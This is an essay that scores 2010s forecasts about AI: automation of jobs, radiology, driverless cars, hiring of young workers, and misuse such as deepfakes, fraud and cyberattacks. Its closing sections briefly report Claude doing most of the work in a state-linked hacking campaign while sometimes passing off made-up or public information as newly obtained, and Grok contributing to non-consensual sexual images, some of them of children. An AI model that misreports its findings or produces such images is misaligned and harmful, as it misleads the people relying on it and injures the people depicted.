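- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities (2028)
- a sizeable part of a major city closed to human drivers (2027)
- electric cars making up 30% of American car sales (2027)
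- a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed (2028)
- a robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door (2028)
- regular tourist flights into orbit (2027)

In the seventh, Brooks predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would take place more than once a week by 2026. They did not, and he admitted he had been too optimistic.

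Brooks gave no probabilities, so a Brier score requires an assumption. If he was 90% sure of each prediction, the six successes score 0.01 each, the failure scores 0.81, and the average is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the 2016 survey (lower is better). The difference mostly reflects his easier questions, since a person who was certain that none of the seven things would happen in time would have scored a perfect zero. Brooks could also choose his questions, unlike the researchers in the survey. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that he almost predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200 but left it out because he knew too little about it.

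The predictions were still useful in 2018, because many people then expected the same developments much sooner. Some readers took offence at his pessimism about electric cars, which made up less than 8.5% of American sales in 2025. Anyone who feared mass unemployment within a few years because robots would soon be driving, making deliveries and caring for the elderly would have benefited from his forecasts.

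Brooks does not treat a pass as proof of accuracy. He called his overall record "a little too optimistic" and now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, though he expects to mark them "not wrong". He also wrote that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for selling a robot that can get around almost any American home are "in real danger", because no laboratory has demonstrated one. By his own rule, a delay makes those predictions safer, so he evidently also thinks of the dates as estimates of when things will arrive. Many of them were too early by that standard.

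His record on AI software is weaker. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that its key paper already existed. He counts LLMs as a success, because they were widely accepted as the next big thing in 2023 and the paper that introduced their network design appeared in 2017, but he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. Counting them is generous, because LLMs are a form of deep learning, not a replacement for it. This prediction bears most directly on whether the progress of the 2010s would continue, and a strict judge would say it has not yet come true.

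Brooks also failed to foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. This fits poorly with his emphasis on how slowly complex technology spreads.

In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't quite what people had promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. He had predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have driverless taxis that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo's passengers now ride with no driver in the car, but Brooks objects that remote staff advise the cars and other workers go out to close doors.

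Remote help does affect costs, and Brooks explains his reasoning openly. He also agreed to count cars like Waymo's towards the prediction about 50 cities. But he introduced the category seven years after making his predictions, and without it he would have a clear miss on Waymo, since most people would call a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless. Levermore had the same freedom to decide what counted, but he was judging other people's forecasts.

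### Short-range skill and long-range dates

Even a good record over six or eight years might not carry over to twenty. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been hard to make.

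In a 2023 study with better data, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about world politics that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects. However, the study deliberately covered things that change slowly and rarely, unlike AI since 2012.

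In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, to forecast AI progress in a tournament. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how much long-term danger they expected from AI or other threats.

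A larger survey gave a similar result. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people around the start of 2025, mostly about test scores and other signs of progress that year. When Epoch AI scored them in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much that progress will change the world, so an outsider can't use good short-range forecasts to decide which of them to believe about 2036.

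### What forecasters now expect by 2036

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts who answer questions about AI repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their views from spring 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than specialists in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did.

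The panel's dates for AGI are much later. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and therefore a lower chance by 2036.

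Some of the panel's questions ask panellists to predict each other's answers, and readers can easily misread the results. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, originally presented one such result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute corrected this to say that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The two figures mean different things, because if everyone agreed that there was a 23% chance of rapid progress, nearly all of them would still choose the same scenario once 2030 came.

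Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, yet just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the answers aren't very consistent. Experts also disagree widely about specific achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only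 30%.

The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough comparison of forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2036. A straight line between the dates that respondents gave in 2016 for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI implies about a 22% chance by 2036. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 for the 2023 survey, which implies about 28%. The real curves are not straight, and both averages give a lot of weight to a minority with early dates. Still, the chance of HLMI by 2036 rose surprisingly little, by about six percentage points, even though the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. This is because the average forecast in 2016 already included a serious possibility of HLMI within twenty years.

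## Whether AI took over work as quickly as forecast

Someone who knew exactly when AI would master a task could still be badly wrong about when people would lose work because of it. An employer first has to buy the system, trust it, fit it into the business and find that it costs less than the people already doing the job. The third claim behind the worry of the 2010s, that harm would come before society had adapted, depends on how long this takes. Three well-known forecasts from the period, about the whole American job market, radiologists and drivers, can be compared with what happened.

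### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The estimate that 47% of American employment was at high risk comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford. They worked in five steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that lists each job's tasks and rates the abilities it requires. These occupations covered 97% of American jobs in 2010.
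2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and gave each a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that, with enough data, the best equipment of the day could do every task in the job.
3. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", or kinds of work that machines did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
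4. They trained a classifier to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings.
5. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and added up the workers in those with a probability above 0.7.

The classifier computes a score f for each occupation from its nine ratings and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. The score is a flexible function of the ratings rather than a simple weighted sum, which allows one rating to matter only when another is high.

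Frey and Osborne checked their method by training the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and testing it on the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. If the researchers had consistently overrated how well machines would do office work, the classifier would have learned the same mistake and scored just as well.

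The high-risk group made up 47% of employment, the medium-risk group (a risk of 0.3 to 0.7) 19%, and the low-risk group 33%.

### What the figure claimed

Frey and Osborne's 47% figure is the share of 2010 employment in occupations that machines could potentially take over within some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". People often quote it as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that automation might create.

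Readers had some excuse for taking "The Future of Employment" as a forecast. "The Future of Employment" describes high-risk occupations as likely to be replaced "relatively soon" and treats its probabilities as a rough timeline. A first wave would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and many factory workers. Replacement would then slow until engineers overcame the technical bottlenecks. Two decades from the paper's publication in 2013 end in 2033, so even on that reading, the forecast has some years left.

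### Doubts about the labels

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, examined each step of the method and traced most of its problems to the 70 labels. Accountants and auditors, for example, were labelled automatable, although O\*NET describes them as interpreting records, giving advice and designing accounting systems, and their tasks include interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland suspected that the machine learning researchers knew little about what many of the jobs involved. The labellers were also told to assume that enough data existed, which left out the work of gathering information. Of the 13 jobs labelled automatable that consisted mainly of non-routine thinking, 12 had average or above-average ratings for gathering information.

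Across all the occupations, the classifier gave higher risks to jobs that needed more dexterity, though these jobs should look safer if dexterity is hard to automate. In the 70 labels, dexterity made no clear difference. Coelli and Borland tried two simpler statistical models and still found no sign that jobs with higher bottleneck ratings were safer, so they attributed the problem more to the labels than to the mathematics.

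The headline figure of 47% also depends heavily on the 0.7 cut-off. The table shows how the share of workers at "high risk" changes with the cut-off. The share at 0.7 is 48% in the table, probably because Coelli and Borland's job counts differ slightly from the original ones.

| Cut-off | Share of workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
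| 0.95 | 17% |

Counting whole occupations may also exaggerate the risk, because people with the same job title do different things. Melanie Arntz and colleagues used workers' own reports of their tasks and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. But Coelli and Borland pointed out that the data grouped jobs into only 39 broad categories, which probably blurred differences between occupations and accounted for most of the gap between this estimate and the higher one based on whole occupations.

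### Two comparisons with later employment

By 2019 Coelli and Borland could also compare the risk scores with five years of employment data. They tested whether occupations with higher scores had grown more slowly than others between 2013 and 2018. They did not test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared, because the original paper had not predicted that.

Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer across the full range of probabilities, with occupations at 100% risk growing 6.6 percentage points more slowly than those at 0%. But the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation between occupations. Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs computers would affect, which was to classify work as routine or non-routine and as manual or mental. Once Coelli and Borland took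 these categories into account, the probabilities added no detectable predictive power. Employment in routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1%, compared with 11–12% in the other three groups. The number of personal care aides nearly doubled to over two million, although the classifier had put them at high risk.

ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 article from an American technology think tank, covers a longer period, from 2013 to the end of 2021. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, which means the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, the job ITIF names as most at risk, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the safest. ITIF wrongly describes the original claim as a prediction that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated", and argues against it partly by citing the 16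 million jobs added across the whole economy.

These comparisons are good evidence against a fast first wave of automation. They are weaker evidence on whether Frey and Osborne ranked the jobs correctly. If companies had barely begun to use the technology, even a perfect ranking would have shown little connection with employment, and other causes, such as an ageing population that needs more care aides, would have hidden whatever effect there was.

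### What the authors thought ten years later

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) revised their view of which jobs were safe from automation after GPT-4. In 2013 they had placed journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk. By 2023 they thought machines could do much of the social and creative work done on a screen, including some negotiation and anything that recombines existing ideas. They still considered work safer if it required meeting people in person, coming up with truly original ideas, or moving through cluttered spaces.

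The revision reverses much of the original order. The 2013 ranking put the best-paid and best-educated workers at the least risk, and drivers and warehouse staff in the first wave. Ten years later, software could write passable code and essays, while driverless vehicles worked mainly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Anyone who used the 2013 ranking to choose a career would have been poorly informed about which abilities machines would gain first.

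Frey and Osborne did not expect mass unemployment from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They compared it with satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city's streets compete with experienced taxi drivers. A study Frey co-wrote found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber entered an American city, because more people could do the work. Early experiments with AI were consistent with this comparison. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and novices gained the most.

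They also doubted that language models could improve much further just by getting larger, and thought GPT-4 might be close to the limit. That looks mistaken now that models can complete much longer tasks, though developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models. Their argument that a job can vanish even if no machine copies how people did it has held up better. Lamplighters lost their work once a substation could switch on the whole street, even though nobody had built a robot to climb lamp-posts. Counting the tasks a machine can imitate would have missed that loss.

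### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton, one of the makers of AlexNet, gave a much narrower forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he allowed ten years at most and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

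Automating radiology seemed a natural extension of the ImageNet results, since radiologists look at digital pictures and decide what they show. The technology arrived quickly. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a 2017 program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the American regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

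Radiology grew anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, and that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. An ageing population and wider health insurance explain part of the growth, so AI may still have reduced demand for radiologists, but by less than other forces increased it.

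Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists did not lose their jobs to AI models that scored well on tests. Most models answer a single question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a lump in the lung. About 60% of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of radiologists' scans. Developers train the models on clear images with agreed diagnoses, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

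Doctors also behave differently when a machine is helping them. In the late 1990s American clinics began to use an earlier kind of software to mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays, after it had done well in trials. By 2010 it was used on about three-quarters of the country's screening images. Researchers who followed seven clinics that had adopted it found that doctors did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same images without it found 68%. Many of those who used the software seemed to take the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. These results were available before 2016 and gave Hinton a good reason to doubt that success in tests would carry over to hospitals.

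Regulation, insurance and payment rules make it hard to use even an accurate program without a doctor. The regulator demands much stronger evidence for software that reads scans on its own, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover it, because one fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, America's public health insurance programmes pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. By one estimate from 2024, 48% of radiologists used any AI.

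Radiologists also do more than read scans, which took only 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all of the reading and every scan still needed the other work, the time per scan would fall to 64% of what it was, and the same staff could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56 times as many scans. Nobody would lose a job if demand then rose by 56%. Demand grew by about that much after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% in eight years. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. Demand would have to rise by far more than 56% to keep all of them employed.

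Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, a radiology news report, adds that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That is a reasonable correction to his forecast, but in 2016 he had also advised against training new radiologists. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, and the current shortage would be considerably worse if students had followed that advice.

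### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies set even earlier dates. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None of this happened. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and in 2022 Ford closed the company that was developing its system.

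Rare events were a large part of the difficulty. Frey and Osborne asked in 2023, for example, how a driverless car would respond to a snowman in the middle of the road. Training data can't include every such situation. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software kept changing how it classified her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

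It also takes a very long time to prove that a car is safe. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles. For a company to be 95% confident that its cars did no worse, they would have to drive about

3 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. They noted that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need more than twelve years. Companies can use injuries, near misses and simulations as earlier evidence, but the public and regulators may not accept these as proof.

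Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, close to the dates forecast in 2016. The delay was mostly in expanding beyond that area. Waymo reported having about 2,500 cars in November 2025, while several million people in the United States drive for a living. Even a fleet ten times that size, with each car doing the work of three drivers, would replace only 75,000 of them. Waymo also relies on remote advisers and roadside helpers, which led Brooks to question whether its cars count as driverless. Employing these workers reduces the savings, but each can support many cars, so the number of workers per ride can keep falling.

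### Young workers in exposed jobs

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, attention has shifted from drivers to office workers. In the most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed.

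The gap has since widened. By June 2026 it had reached 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier on the same measure, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The 19% is a comparison between two groups and does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others:

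0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace.

More experienced workers show no similar gap. The change came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and base pay has stayed nearly the same. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people use it more to support their own work.

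This pattern can be consistent with Frey and Osborne's expectation that novices would benefit most, though the two seem to conflict. An AI assistant that makes a beginner as good as an experienced colleague also makes the colleague faster, so an employer may hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are better at textbook knowledge, which is most of what young graduates have, than at knowledge people gain through practice.

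Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. According to Fortune (2026), Google's economists blamed rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations or allow for remote work. But they describe their results as patterns rather than proof of a cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences were visible before AI was in wide use, and the estimates are larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain from 2022, which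 makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk in one company's records.

Studies of whole labour markets have mostly found little effect from AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Many used chatbots and saved some time, but two years after ChatGPT's release there was no measurable effect on their pay or hours. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. A change limited to beginners could easily be hidden in averages like these, so these findings are consistent with the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see no widespread loss of jobs.

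A rough calculation shows how far the effect is from the threshold set at the start, a rise in unemployment of five percentage points. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 are a twelfth of American workers and that two-fifths of them would normally be in the more exposed occupations. A shortfall of 19% is then

1/12 × 2/5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.6% of all jobs.

Some of these people will have found other work, so the effect on unemployment would be smaller. The job losses matter a great deal to the people concerned, and companies that hire too few beginners now could be short of experienced staff later, but this isn't a national crisis. Some companies, including Snap and Block, have named AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. Their statements are weak evidence, since a company that wants to cut costs may prefer to give new technology as the reason.

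Adoption has been fast by historical standards but far from complete. In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and by mid-2025 about 9% did. The Bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, which explains part of the rise to roughly a fifth of firms by 2026. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, so the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

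### Does software escape the delay?

AI deployment lagged in radiology and driving for the same four reasons: rare cases, liability for mistakes, jobs made up of many tasks, and demand that grows as the work gets cheaper. But both fields are unusually dangerous and tightly regulated, and each reason applies differently to work done entirely on a computer.

Rare cases also occur in software and writing, but mistakes there usually do less harm. Frey and Osborne argue that AI spreads where people can tolerate its mistakes. An invented reference in an essay is easy to delete, and a programmer can test code before anyone uses it. Mousa gives the example of content moderation, where each error does little harm and the volume is huge, and machines make 94% of the decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. But some software runs banks and hospitals, where a rare fault can do as much harm as a crash.

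Liability is also weaker, since no law requires a licensed person to sign marketing copy or most computer programs, and no insurer has to approve them. Companies still worry about their reputations, which protects some senior jobs but few junior ones. Frey and Osborne noted, for example, that Amazon gave its biggest suppliers a human account manager while AI handled smaller contracts.

Office jobs, like hospital jobs, consist of many tasks, which slows their automation. Besides writing code, a programmer has to find out what the customer wants, and a lawyer has to win the client's trust. Beginners tend to get the simpler, better-defined tasks, so having a mix of tasks protects experienced workers more, which fits the payroll data. This protection may not last as long as in radiology, because a general language model can be used for a new task without the separate product and approval that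 each radiology model needs.

Rising demand is the hardest factor to predict. Cheaper software might lead companies to order much more of it, as hospitals did with scans. Frey and Osborne doubted that demand for entertainment and other content would grow this way, because people have only so many hours to read and watch. If they are right, writers and designers will lose work or pay sooner than programmers, even if AI is equally good at all three jobs.

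The lag is therefore likely to be shorter for software-only work than for the work of radiologists and drivers, though nobody has measured how much shorter. Companies can also reduce staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, which can happen quickly without looking like a wave of automation.

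## Whether misuse and loss of control became large problems

If better AI perception and generation were going to do serious harm before society adapted, the harm should have appeared first in deliberate misuse. Hospitals and taxi companies have to wait until AI is reliable, approved and insured, but a fraudster can already make money from a fake voice that fools one listener in fifty.

### From photographs to threats

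The main forecast of such harm is the 2018 report on malicious use by Brundage and colleagues, 26 researchers who built on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They started from two trends. The best programs' accuracy on ImageNet had risen from about 70% to 98%, and generated faces had gone from crude to nearly photographic within a few years.

Some threats followed directly from the progress in AI. A program that recognises faces and finds its way through a building could guide a weapon to a particular person, and one that generates pictures, text and sound could impersonate somebody. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also treated the progress as a sign that AI would soon do other things useful to attackers, because the methods were recent and fairly general. It cautioned that robotics had changed much less, and that fast progress on popular tasks means less than it seems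 to, because researchers often choose tasks on which progress is easy.

The rest of the argument is mostly about costs. Once someone has trained a system, running another copy is cheap, and the software spreads easily. In spear phishing, a criminal researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. In an invented example, each message costs $30 in skilled labor, 3% of them succeed, and a success brings in $500. The expected return is 0.03 × $500 = $15, so the criminal loses money and looks for richer victims. If software writes an equally good message for 10 cents, it becomes profitable to attack anyone with more than about $3 to lose.

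Brundage and colleagues called this the expansion of existing threats. They expected new threats too, such as imitated voices, drone swarms too large for people to steer, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems. They also expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. A co-author spoke more loosely of "the next five to ten years" in a University of Cambridge announcement (2018), while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) again gives five. The paper presented its scenarios as illustrations rather than definite forecasts, and most of its predictions assumed that nobody developed adequate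 defences. That condition is sensible, but it makes the predictions hard to refute, since any harm that failed to appear may have been prevented by good defences.

Overall, they expected quite modest problems. They thought the worst attacks were the least likely, because governments and large companies would protect themselves first. They thought small and medium attacks might continue, with a gradual loss of trust, and that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

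### Elections

One of their scenarios was a realistic video of a leader making inflammatory remarks that the leader never made. Many people feared such deepfakes before the 2020 American election, but few appeared. NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* attributed this to the fact that simpler tricks still worked. Nieman Lab described a study that found deepfakes would probably have been no more persuasive than simpler fakes.

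By 2024 the tools were far better and almost free. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. Half involved no attempt to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a video editor or voice actor could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. Fakes made without AI, such as a video of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words, were also much more common. In one count of false claims about the American election, they appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

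The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, it cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury acquitted him in 2025. Nobody repeated the tactic during the campaign.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that demand limits political lies more than supply does. People mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, and partisans who wanted such stories had plenty before AI. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the elections of 2023 and 2024, likewise concludes that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI did. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions failed but says there is too little data to call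 AI harmless. Lists of known cases miss whatever circulates in private messages and can't measure the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. But these gaps could hide a modest effect more easily than serious disruption of an election.

Romania came closest to having a large problem with AI misuse in an election. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, and its reasons included the undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The published evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts and undeclared payments on TikTok, so AI was at most a contributing cause. AI in campaigns was still an issue in April 2026, when The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described the spread of deepfakes in the campaign for that year's congressional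 elections.

### Fraud and sexual images

The technical side of the forecast came true. In 2019 people could tell StyleGAN's faces from real ones better than chance. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested a newer version of StyleGAN, and participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, listeners judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

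Criminals noticed. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. Totals are harder to come by because victims often don't know whether AI was involved, but an upper limit is easy to work out. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from all kinds of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, and the country's output was about $29 trillion:

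16.6 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 0.06%.

Even if AI had caused all the reported fraud losses, true losses would have to be about 17 times as large to reach 1% of national output, the threshold set earlier for a large problem. The reported total leaves out many frauds that victims never reported, but it also includes many that didn't need AI.

The clearest failure to adapt involves sexual images. In late 2017, shortly before Brundage and colleagues finished their paper, Reddit users began putting other people's faces into pornographic videos. The paper mentions this and notes that Reddit and other sites were cracking down. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. "Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, then removed the need for any skill. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people have downloaded pornographic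 deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, and that Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to millions of sexual images of people who had not consented, some of them children. A German think tank linked fifty members of the European Parliament to such material.

This harm falls short of the threshold for a large problem, which is based on deaths, lost output, unemployment and broken institutions, none of which measures it well. Someone who gave more weight to the humiliation of a very large number of people, most of them women and girls, could reasonably call it a large problem already. It came directly from the advances in face generation that impressed people in the 2010s.

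Lawmakers acted sooner on election deepfakes than on sexual ones. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts twenty American states with laws on AI-generated election material, fifteen of which passed theirs in 2024. Most of these laws only require a label, and a federal judge suspended one of California's stricter ones on free speech grounds. A federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes without consent followed in May 2025.

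A European Union ban on selling or using AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse, took effect on 2 December 2026. It also applies to services that lack adequate safeguards against such use, and companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available, and three countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge the ban, but it came nine years after the first deepfakes.

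### Cyberattacks

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they cited a poll at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within twelve months. The first documented espionage campaign run largely by AI became public only in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

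The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude's reports sometimes presented made-up or already public information as newly obtained, so somebody had to check them. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little to verify the account, and the company had an interest in showing how capable its model was and how well it watched for abuse. Still, the campaign closely fits the 2018 argument about costs, since a few people could attack many organisations at once.

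Ordinary criminals have since begun using AI too. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into systems for money, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). Attacks that once took days from entry to final damage took a few hours, and criminals returned within days to victims who had not fully cleaned their systems.

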